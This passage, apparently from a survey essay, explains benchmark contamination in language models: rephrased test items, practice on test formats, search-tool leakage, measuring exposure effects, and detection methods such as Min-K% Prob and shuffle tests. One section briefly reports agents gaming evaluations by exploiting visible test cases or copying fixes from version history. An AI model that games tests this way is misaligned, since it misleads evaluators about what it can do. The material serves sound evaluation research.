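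Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS responded to the criticism by arguing that the incident shows that openness works, since outsiders could find the questions only because the data was public. His argument is good, but the consortium's other two assurances are weaker. It says that the affected data is a tiny fraction of the corpus, and all of QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for its phase. But a small share of trillions of words can still contain many copies of a few hundred questions. The consortium also cites a re-evaluation on withheld test questions, which The Decoder reports as confirming the results, but Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium.

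A semantic duplicate is a training text worded differently from a test item, such that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Unlike a rephrased item, it may have been written independently of the benchmark. Suppose a test item asks how many committees of three a club of ten members can form, and a training text asks how many triangles one can draw with corners chosen from ten points on a circle. Both answers are the number of ways to choose three things from ten, which is 120. Semantic duplicates weaken the no-exposure premise only if test items have more of them in the training data than new tasks do. If new tasks have just as many, the model will get the same help with them.

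### Practice on the kind of task

A model can also improve on a test without seeing any of its items or their equivalents, by training on the kind of task the test sets. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Examples are adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining text and choosing the pretraining mix by testing which data sources raise benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

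They tested 56 base models, which are models that have gone through pretraining but not the later tuning that makes an assistant. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and took MMLU and GSM8K. Because scores rise with the amount of computation spent on pretraining, the researchers had to separate its effect from that of a model's age. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

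where A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, r is the accuracy of random guessing and c_e is the point on the log C scale where models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

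The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and trained each model on the data three times. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. Older models had improved far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already had much of this kind of training. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not brought all models to the same level.

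To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reproduced the gap. They gave copies of the older models practice, and the copies gained a lead over the originals similar to the newer models' lead. When they then gave both groups more practice, the lead disappeared.

Another experiment helps distinguish practice from copied items. Prompts for ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually don't list the possible answers. The evaluator calculates which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this format. When the researchers listed the choices and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, a large gap appeared. When they removed the list from MMLU, the gap there was no longer significant. If the newer models had memorised the answers, we would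 expect them to lead in both formats. They seem to have become better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more.

The no-exposure premise still holds for a claim about other multiple-choice questions, because the skill will work on those too. The deployment-match premise is weaker, since people who ask a model a question rarely supply four possible answers. The same practice also makes rankings less reliable. On GSM8K, it moved the average model by 7.7 places and one model by 21.

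Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude did better at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers let everyone do it instead of banning it. Equal practice is harder to arrange for language models. An evaluator needs enough practice material and the means to fine-tune every model, and can't easily correct for a developer's private practice data. The 56 models also predate the current generation, so we can't infer the size of the gap among current models from the figures of 7 and 19 points.

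### Material found during the test

Exposure can also happen after training. A model with a search tool may find a page that reproduces the test question, or an agent may find the answer in the files the testers gave it. Both can happen even when the item was written after the training cutoff.

Reddy M and Karmakar measured how easily a search would find MMLU answers. They sampled 513 questions, nine from each of 57 subjects, sent the first 150 characters of each to a web search service and collected the text snippets from the top five results. For 25.3% of the questions, the snippets contained the correct answer. For 13.8%, they also contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, so the search had probably found the question itself. The remaining 11.5% are ambiguous, because a page may simply state the relevant fact, and a short answer can match by accident. Because no language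 model did the searching, the figures show how many answers were within easy reach of a model with a search tool, but not how often a model would use them or how much its score would rise.

If a firm's system will have a search tool when deployed, it can fairly use one during the test, for example to look up a melting point. Searching becomes contamination when it turns up a page that lists the test's own questions and answers. No such page will exist for a new task, so using one undermines the no-exposure premise. On GPQA, experts from other fields reached only 34% with ordinary searching, while anyone who found a copy of the dataset could score 100%.

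Files in the task itself can make either the no-exposure premise or the scoring premise fail. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on cases in which systems exploited test cases they could see instead of completing the task. Suppose an agent can read the three tests that will check its program, and writes one that returns the right output only for those three inputs. The item counts as solved although the agent has not solved it, so the scoring premise fails. If an agent instead copies the human fix from the project's version history, as happened in SWE-bench Pro, the bug is fixed and the score is correct. But the no-exposure premise fails, because a project's history holds no fix for a bug that is still open.

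### Whether the advantage carries over

All these cases raise the same question, which can serve as a criterion: access to some material contaminates a score, with respect to a given claim, if the advantage it gives would be absent on a new task of the kind that the claim is about. Partial cases need a number. Let g_T be the exposure effect on the tested items, and g_K the gain that the same exposure would bring on new tasks of kind K, the kind in the claim. The score then overstates performance on K by

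$$g_T - g_K$$

percentage points, over and above any difference between the test and K that existed before the exposure. If a model memorises answers and learns nothing else from them, g_K is zero and the whole exposure effect is inflation. If it learns a method that works equally well everywhere, the difference is zero and nothing needs correcting.

The criterion also needs the definition's requirement that the model had access to test material. *BAITBENCH* treats repeated scoring on the same test as another way for information about the test to reach a model. A team that publishes the best score from 20 agents benefits from luck that will not carry over to new tasks, but none of the agents had access to test material. It is better to treat this as a statistical error in selecting a system, since the remedy is a fresh test rather than a search of the training data.

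A textbook in the training data does not contaminate a benchmark score for most claims, but it can for some. Suppose an item asks for the possible sizes of a subgroup in a group of 12 elements, and the textbook explains Lagrange's theorem (the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group). The model can use the theorem on any new problem about groups, so its score is not contaminated. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise does not count training on other material from the same field as contamination. But suppose the item asks for a proof of Lagrange's theorem, and a reader takes success as a sign that the model can prove results nobody has proved before. The score is contaminated for that claim, because the model could have learned the proof from the textbook, which it could not do for an unproved result.

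A Django item in OpenAI's report is harder to classify. Its hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", that the code it had been given might be older, and that it would add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI attributes the model's knowledge to Django's release notes, though a model could also have learned about the parameter from later documentation or code.

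One can defend this as ordinary knowledge for a programmer. Django developers read release notes, and a model that knows about `edit_only` can use it in any website built on version 4.1 or later. If the claim is that GPT-5.2 can write Django applications, the advantage carries over. But the task is set before the parameter existed, when the original programmer still had to choose the name that the release notes later described. People mostly read SWE-bench scores as evidence that a model can resolve new bug reports. For that claim, GPT-5.2 had privileged access, because no release notes describe the solution to a bug that has just been filed.

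This item would still be flawed without the exposure, however. A model that solved the problem as stated but did not guess the name would fail the tests and be wrongly marked as incorrect. A model that has learned about later Django versions can avoid this failure, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how much each has learned about those versions.

The answer depends even more on the claim when a developer trains on thousands of new problems written in the style of a benchmark. Suppose this practice raises a model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 60% to 72%, and raises success on unseen problems of the same style by 12 points, but raises success on the questions that a firm's engineers ask by only 2. Then g_T − g_K is zero for a claim about problems in that style and 10 points for a claim about the engineers' questions. The gain is shallow generalization,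 because it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but little beyond them. One could also describe the 10 points as a failure of the deployment-match premise, since the test is now less representative of the engineers' questions. Either description is acceptable as long as one subtracts the 10 points only once.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* uses a simpler rule for its experiments, which counts training on a benchmark's test portion, altered or not, as contamination, but not fine-tuning on its training portion. This rule gives experimenters the clean groups they need, but it doesn't take into account what a reader wants to conclude from the score. It also requires knowing which portion is which, and the consortium behind Soofi S did not know.

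That consortium's model remains an example of the problem even without the GPQA questions, because QA-base was designed to supply it with rephrased practice questions from many benchmarks. Among the nine models in the main comparisons by Droste and colleagues, Soofi S ranked first on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, but fourth on LBPP, a programming benchmark they describe as contamination-aware. Practice or exposure could produce that pattern, but so could differences in the skills these benchmarks require. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the same model without the practice material and testing both versions on new programming tasks.

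## How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test item in a model's training data shows that exposure happened, but not how much it changed the score. The model may have seen the item once, early in training, and retained nothing, or it may have memorized an answer it could have worked out anyway. Measuring the effect of exposure requires knowing what the same model would have scored without it, which nobody observed.

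For an exposed item i, let Y_i(1) be the model's chance of success after the exposure and Y_i(0) its chance without it. Averaging the difference over all n exposed items gives the mean exposure effect:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

If exposure reached a share c of the items and had no effect on the rest, a model with an observed score S would have had a clean score of

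$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - c\tau$$

Suppose the coding agent scores 80%, its training data contained 30% of the bug reports (c = 0.3), and exposure raised its success on those by an average of 20 points (τ = 20). Its clean score is 80 − 0.3 × 20, or 74%. The clean score depends on τ as well as c. With the same 30%, it would be 80% if τ were zero and 65% if τ were 50 points.

### Comparing exposed items with the others

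One might try to estimate τ by comparing success rates on the exposed and unexposed items. Suppose the agent resolves 94% of the 150 exposed bugs and 74% of the other 350, which again makes 80% overall. If the two groups are equally hard, τ is 20 points and the clean score is 74%. But suppose the exposed bugs are easier, and the agent would have resolved 90% of them unaided. Then τ is only 4 points and the clean score is 78.8%. If b_E and b_U are the success rates on exposed and unexposed items that the agent would have had without any exposure, then

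$$\text{gap} = \tau + (b_E - b_U)$$

and the test results alone can't separate the two terms.

Exposed items may well be easier, because simple problems appear in more textbooks and tutorials. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for equivalents of programming-competition problems from CodeForces and found them more often for the easier problems. If a benchmark's hardest problems attract the most discussion online, its exposed items could instead be harder, which would reverse the bias.

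Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the estimated performance gain as the full score minus the score on the items that a search did not find in the training data. It equals c times the gap, so it equals cτ only if the exposed items are as hard as the rest. They acknowledge that choosing a search method because it produces large gains may favor one that picks out easy items.

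### Copies of a test in pretraining

Researchers can avoid this problem by putting test items into training data themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with the test set of MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with answers that a program can check. They trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, solutions included. They trained each model on 20 tokens (short fragments of text) per parameter. The copies replaced web text, so adding them did not change the total amount of training.

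Models trained on up to ten copies of the test scored about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest's. An accidental leak into pretraining would rarely be that large. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, even though those copies were a smaller share of their training text.

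A single copy lowered the models' loss but did not affect their accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model assigns them a higher probability. By extrapolating from their uncontaminated models, they estimated that the loss of such models would never fall below 3.594, however much computation went into training. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a loss below that. The estimate relies on extrapolating from very small models, but the measured losses show that exposure can clearly lower a model's loss without changing its score.

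The gains also disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. Accuracy on these versions was at most 0.04%, however many copies the models had seen. The models had memorised the text of the solutions and learned no usable mathematics from it. But models this small can solve almost no MATH problems to begin with, so we can't infer from this what a more capable model would learn from the same copies.

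When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models for longer on fresh web text, the loss on MATH fell for uncontaminated models but rose for contaminated ones as they forgot memorised solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for models that had seen more. The heavily exposed models generally got better at new problems, but forgetting the old solutions raised their test loss by more than this improvement lowered it. A drop in a test score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the effect of earlier exposure is wearing off.

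The size of the effect also depended on the sampling temperature used during testing. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but reduced those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40.

Long solutions suffered most, because a model reciting from memory has to get every token right. If each token had a 99% chance, the model would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In practice, models usually become surer of the next token the further they get. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token t roughly follows e + At^(−α), where e is a floor and α sets how fast the loss approaches it. Adding this up over a solution of T tokens gives the chance of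 reciting all of it:

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-e(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If e is well above zero, the model's chance of reciting a solution falls exponentially with the solution's length. If e is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite very long solutions. Only heavily exposed models reached this second state.

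They also found a grading error in a widely used evaluation package, which scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70% until its developers fixed it in August 2025. A grading error like this can lower a score by as much as a large exposure effect raises it.

### A matched comparison in larger models

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; a different Singh from the one above) measured exposure effects in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each task is a database query or a short Python function with one value missing, and the model picks the value from four candidates. An arbitrary code printed in the task determines which candidate is correct. Nothing in the task reveals the link between code and value, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess.

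Singh wrote 1,024 tasks for database queries and 1,024 for Python, and divided each group into halves, A and B. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on the links for half A and the other on the links for half B. Every task has one result from an adapter that had learned its link and one from a similarly trained adapter that had not. The average difference between these results directly estimates τ, because both come from the same task and its difficulty cancels out.

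The effect was 3.2 points on queries and 7.2 on Python for Mistral, and 10.7 on queries and 4.3 on Python for Gemma. Every 95% interval excluded zero. Unlike the gains on MATH, these persisted when the tasks were changed. They were between 3.2 and 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and between 2.8 and 5.6 when the names of tables and fields changed. Every version still contained the code that the model had learned, which helps explain why the gains persisted.

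These figures can't be used to correct a real benchmark score. Unexposed models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, and exposed ones scored between 28% and 36%. If a model recalls the link in a share r of tasks and guesses in the others, its accuracy is 25 + 75r per cent, so these models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the links after 64 training examples of each. Singh also chose the temperature and a factor that scales each adapter's influence, and different choices would probably have changed the effects. Singh is the only author and trained each adapter once. The work's main contribution is its design, which other researchers could apply to more natural tasks.

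### Equivalent items and the unseen half

In Singh's tasks, learning one link did not help with another. But on an ordinary benchmark, a model that trains on some items may also get better at the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with semantic duplicates, which are equivalent to test items but worded differently.

They first looked for such duplicates in Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They represented each text as a list of numbers, retrieved the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and used a language model to judge which were real duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The filters that developers use to remove test items from training data caught few of them. The best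 single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard their prevalence figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms accumulate when the judge examines many texts per item. If it checked 100 texts per item and wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, with independent errors, it would flag 63% of the items that had no real duplicate. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of these errors.

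The MBPP figure also needs careful interpretation, because duplicates in the training data matter only if new tasks have fewer of them. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. This is a standard exercise, and a new one at that level would probably have duplicates in the training data too.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split three benchmarks in half: MuSR (reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related control benchmark to see whether any gain extended beyond the original benchmark. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table gives the range of accuracies.

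| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuned on | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR; TrueDetective | nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic; ARC-Challenge | nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
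| MBPP; HumanEval | nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained at least 20 points on items it had never seen, nearly as much as on the items it had trained on. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied items, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with the duplicated items and the rest. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates helped little, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score. Fine-tuning on texts close in meaning to the test items, but not duplicates of them, did not clearly raise scores on any of the three benchmarks.

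The duplicates may not be responsible for the whole gain. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked answers that Olmo 3 trained on, and worked answers from a better model led to larger gains. Olmo 3 may therefore have gained partly by learning how a stronger model reasons through such puzzles. Two of the benchmarks were contaminated before the experiment began. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error its developers have since corrected.

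Spiesberger and colleagues interpret the results as shallow generalization, but they concede that the control benchmarks are only weak evidence that the gains stop at the benchmark itself. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard for it to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and we wouldn't expect practice on logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval is the control most similar to its benchmark, MBPP, and after training on semantic duplicates, the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the MBPP score did. The model seems to have learned something more widely useful, at least for short programming tasks.

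Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of exposure. From their search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR, adding four semantic duplicates of each of 125 items to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, the exposed models scored higher on the unseen half than models trained without the duplicates, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

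The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest of these. There was no difference between the exposed and unexposed models after five passes, and more than half of the exposed model's final lead came from a drop in the unexposed model's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%. This much exposure is also realistic only for a benchmark as widely duplicated as MBPP. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, but the duplicates they added made up 5% of the fine-tuning set.

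### Why the clean subset may not be clean

These results undermine a common way of correcting for contamination, which is to drop the exposed items and report the score on the rest. The formula S − cτ assumes that exposure has no effect on the unexposed items. If it raises success on them by an average of σ points, the clean score is

$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - c\tau - (1-c)\sigma$$

For the agent with a score of 80%, c at 30% and τ at 20 points, a σ of 10 points gives a clean score of 80 − (0.3 × 20) − (0.7 × 10), or 67%. If the two groups of items are equally hard, the agent resolves 87% of the exposed bugs and 77% of the others. Dropping the exposed items would give a score of 77%, still 10 points above the clean score.

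In the MuSR experiment, the model fine-tuned on exact duplicates scored 87.9% on the seen half and 87.3% on the unseen half. Fine-tuning had raised both scores by more than 20 points, but comparing only these two figures would suggest that exposure had added less than a point.

Whether to subtract σ depends on the claim, as it does with practice on a benchmark's style of problem. The gain counts towards a claim about other MuSR-style stories, but it counts towards a claim about reasoning in general only if the model also improves on other reasoning tasks.

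### Forgetting during long training

Other experiments suggest that exposure often matters much less. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on text that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Some questions appeared 4 times, others 12, about 36 or 144 times, and another 10,000 never appeared. Because the researchers assigned the questions to these groups, the difference in accuracy between a repeated group and the held-out one is a sound estimate of τ.

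Including test questions in the training text raised scores substantially when models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the amount a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model recommended. A 774-million-parameter model correctly answered 49% of the questions that were not in its training text, 65% of those that appeared four times and 96% of those that appeared 144 times. The effect shrank with more training text. For a 124-million-parameter model, 12 repetitions added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but made no measurable difference at 15 times that amount. Recent models are often trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

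Bordt and colleagues exposed a model to benchmark questions only during one early stretch of training and tracked the effect. The model's advantage on those questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then declined. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, the advantage was gone even for questions the model had seen 144 times. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete, so new text was part of the cause.

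They found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3. Adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ. What the model learned at step t₁ then contributes to the weights at step t₂ only in the proportion

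$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, for example, the contribution falls to 5% after about 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues apply it to larger models and estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough, since early data also influences what a model learns later. By these estimates, most of the training data, including everything from the final stages, could still affect the score.

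Forgetting therefore protects most against test items that enter with early web text. It protects much less against items that arrive late, such as the rephrased GPQA questions in a later phase of training Soofi S, or the test items in the fine-tuning that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. Bordt and colleagues tested forgetting only in pretraining, with exact copies of test items and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

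They also found no spillover to unseen items. A heavily exposed model scored 42.2% on the held-out questions and an unexposed one 41.9%, a difference well within chance. But all the benchmarks contained questions that nearly repeated each other or revealed each other's answers, and they had removed these near-duplicates before splitting the questions. This removed 29,756 of the 33,410 questions in Social IQa, a test of social common sense. A real benchmark keeps its near-duplicates, so exposure to some of its questions may well help with the others. The small models in this experiment also chose among answers without writing out any reasoning, so they had less opportunity to learn a method than Olmo 3 did.

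### When overlap goes with higher scores

Singh and colleagues looked for exposure effects in existing models. They searched the pretraining data of four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion) for runs of text that also appeared in test items from 13 benchmarks.

Overlap often went with higher scores. The largest Llama 1 model scored 25 points higher on the full benchmark than on the clean subset for BIG-Bench Hard, 18 points higher for HumanEval, and at least 10 points higher for MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge). In other cases, overlap seemed to make no difference. The search flagged up to half of the items in Social IQa and COPA (a test of cause and effect), but none of the models did significantly better on the full benchmark than on the clean subset. For the Pythia models, the most lenient settings flagged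 up to about 90% of the items in MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, again with no significant gain.

Larger Llama 1 models often gained more than smaller ones from overlap between the benchmarks and the training data, but they gained less on the benchmarks where Llama 1 scored highest, possibly because they could already solve most of those items. The weaker Pythia models may have lacked the capacity to use what they had seen.

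The large gains are probably overestimates of cτ. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold for counting an item as contaminated that gave the most statistically significant gain. This favours thresholds that happen to separate easy items from hard ones. They acknowledge that their results are correlations. The gains could instead be underestimates if exposure also raised scores on the items counted as clean.

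### What would reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the test tasks. In Bordt and colleagues' study, four copies of 10,000 questions made up about 0.013% of a 774-million-parameter model's training text and raised its score by more than 15 points. Ten copies of MATH made up about 0.2% of the training text for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, yet accuracy barely changed. A slight increase in the probability of the right answer can change a model's choice on a multiple-choice question, but reciting a solution requires remembering hundreds of tokens in order.

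The effect of exposure also depends on its timing and relative size. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that fresh text dilutes the effect for written solutions, as was previously known mainly for multiple choice. They suggest that the copies' share of the training text may matter more than the number of copies. They also cite a study of programming models in which exposure during pretraining affected scores much less if the developers fine-tuned the model afterwards, and a machine translation study in which exposure inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model more than those of a 1-billion-parameter one.

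The results still conflict on unseen items, which exposure helped models answer on MuSR but not in the experiments that used small models. One explanation is that a model has to be capable enough to extract a method from the examples. Another is that the worked answers taught the method and the duplicates themselves contributed little. An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same duplicates, with and without worked answers, and giving a comparison group equally good worked answers to unrelated puzzles. The control benchmark would have to require similar reasoning and be easy enough for every model to score well above chance.

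## Detecting exposure, and what a clean result shows

In the experiments above, researchers knew which test items a model had seen because they had put them in its training data. Someone evaluating a finished model has to either search the training data, which few developers release, or look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour.

A detection test's sensitivity is the share of exposed cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unexposed cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both rates, so papers usually report the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random exposed case gets a higher detection score than a random unexposed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

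An AUC can sound better than it is. If the detection scores of exposed and unexposed items follow normal curves with equal spread, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% has

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share of the normal curve back into a position on it. An AUC of 0.72 then means that the detector catches only about 21% of the exposed items. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the formula gives a rough idea of what a published AUC is worth.

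### Searching the training data

To search for copied text, a tester cuts each benchmark item into overlapping runs of words, removes capitals and punctuation, and looks for the runs in the training data. The tester flags an item if enough of its runs appear there. The search requires data from every stage of training. A search of the pretraining text alone would have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

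A match shows that the training data contained some of a benchmark's text, but not necessarily its questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) warn in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that such searches can have many false positives, and give SQuAD as an example. SQuAD is a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages even if it never saw the questions.

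Searches for copied text also miss paraphrases and translations. No general figure exists for their sensitivity, but the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried on Olmo 3's data caught few of the semantic duplicates.

### Testing how probable the model finds a text

Without the training data, a tester can check whether the model predicts an item's text suspiciously well. The best-known method is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It relies on the assumption that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The tester obtains the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, then averages the lowest 20%, which would be ten tokens for a 50-token question. If the average is above a chosen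 threshold, the tester concludes that the text was probably in the training data. The method requires the model's token probabilities but not a second model.

Shi and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia articles about events. The articles the models had seen in training dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, after the models were trained. Its average AUC across five models was 0.72, against 0.67 for a method that uses the probability of the whole text. In a test on GPT-3 with 512-word excerpts from books, its AUC was 0.88. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models, and harder when the training set was larger or contained fewer copies of the text.

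These figures may be too favourable because the seen and unseen articles came from different years. The method may partly have detected that recent events were unfamiliar, which would not help it tell a seen question from an unseen one written in the same year. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports lower average AUCs for Min-K% Prob, between 0.56 and 0.62 depending on text length, and between 0.53 and 0.58 on paraphrases. By the formula above, an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 8% to 11%.

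*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method also tends to produce false positives on texts made up of common words. Many school-level test questions fit that description. A variant called Min-K%++ corrects for this by comparing each token's probability with those of all the alternatives, but companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide the full set of probabilities.

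### Testing the order of the items

A tester using Min-K% Prob has to guess how probable an unseen text would be. Oren and colleagues avoid this by comparing the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to the same items in a different order. Most benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order, which a model trained on the published file may have learned.

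The tester joins all the items into one text in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The tester then shuffles the items m times and does the same for each shuffle. If the model finds b of the shuffles more probable than the published order, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

and the tester reports exposure if p is at most 5%. The false-positive rate is exact because, for a model that never saw the file, the published order is just another random shuffle. With 99 shuffles, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has exactly a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds however the model works and whatever else its developers trained it on.

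The guarantee fails if the order of the questions carries information, for example because they are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's subject files had this problem and left them out. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle their items before publication and say that they did.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1%. To get stronger evidence with a reasonable amount of computation, Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks, compare the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and run a t-test on the differences. The false-positive rate of this version is only approximately correct.

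They checked both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on text containing ten known test sets, most with about 1,000 items. Both versions detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a follow-up with one to seven copies, the limit of reliable detection was about four copies. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies raised multiple-choice scores by more than 15 points, so exposure near the test's limit can substantially affect scores.

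They then examined Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. The clearest sign of exposure was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on the easier part of ARC, which they considered borderline because they had run so many tests. They also found weaker signs that Llama 2 and Mistral had seen parts of MMLU.

The test detects only a copied file or a long stretch of one. It will probably miss items that appeared in the training data one at a time in forum posts, in a shuffled fine-tuning set, or in translation.

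### Asking the model to fill in the blanks

A tester who can only send text and read replies can ask the model to recite a benchmark item, or to complete one from its opening words. Oren and colleagues point out that these methods have no guaranteed false-positive rate and work only if the model has memorised the text well enough to reproduce it. Verbatim recall is strong evidence of exposure when the wording is arbitrary, as with the Django fix that OpenAI obtained from Gemini 3 Flash using automated probes for SWE-bench Verified.

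Other prompts hide part of an item. In one version, the tester hides a wrong answer choice, tells the model which choice is correct and asks for the exact wording of the hidden one. In another, the tester removes a word from the question and asks the model to supply it. Reddy M and Karmakar tried both on six models with 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half the words of the hidden choice or supplied the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

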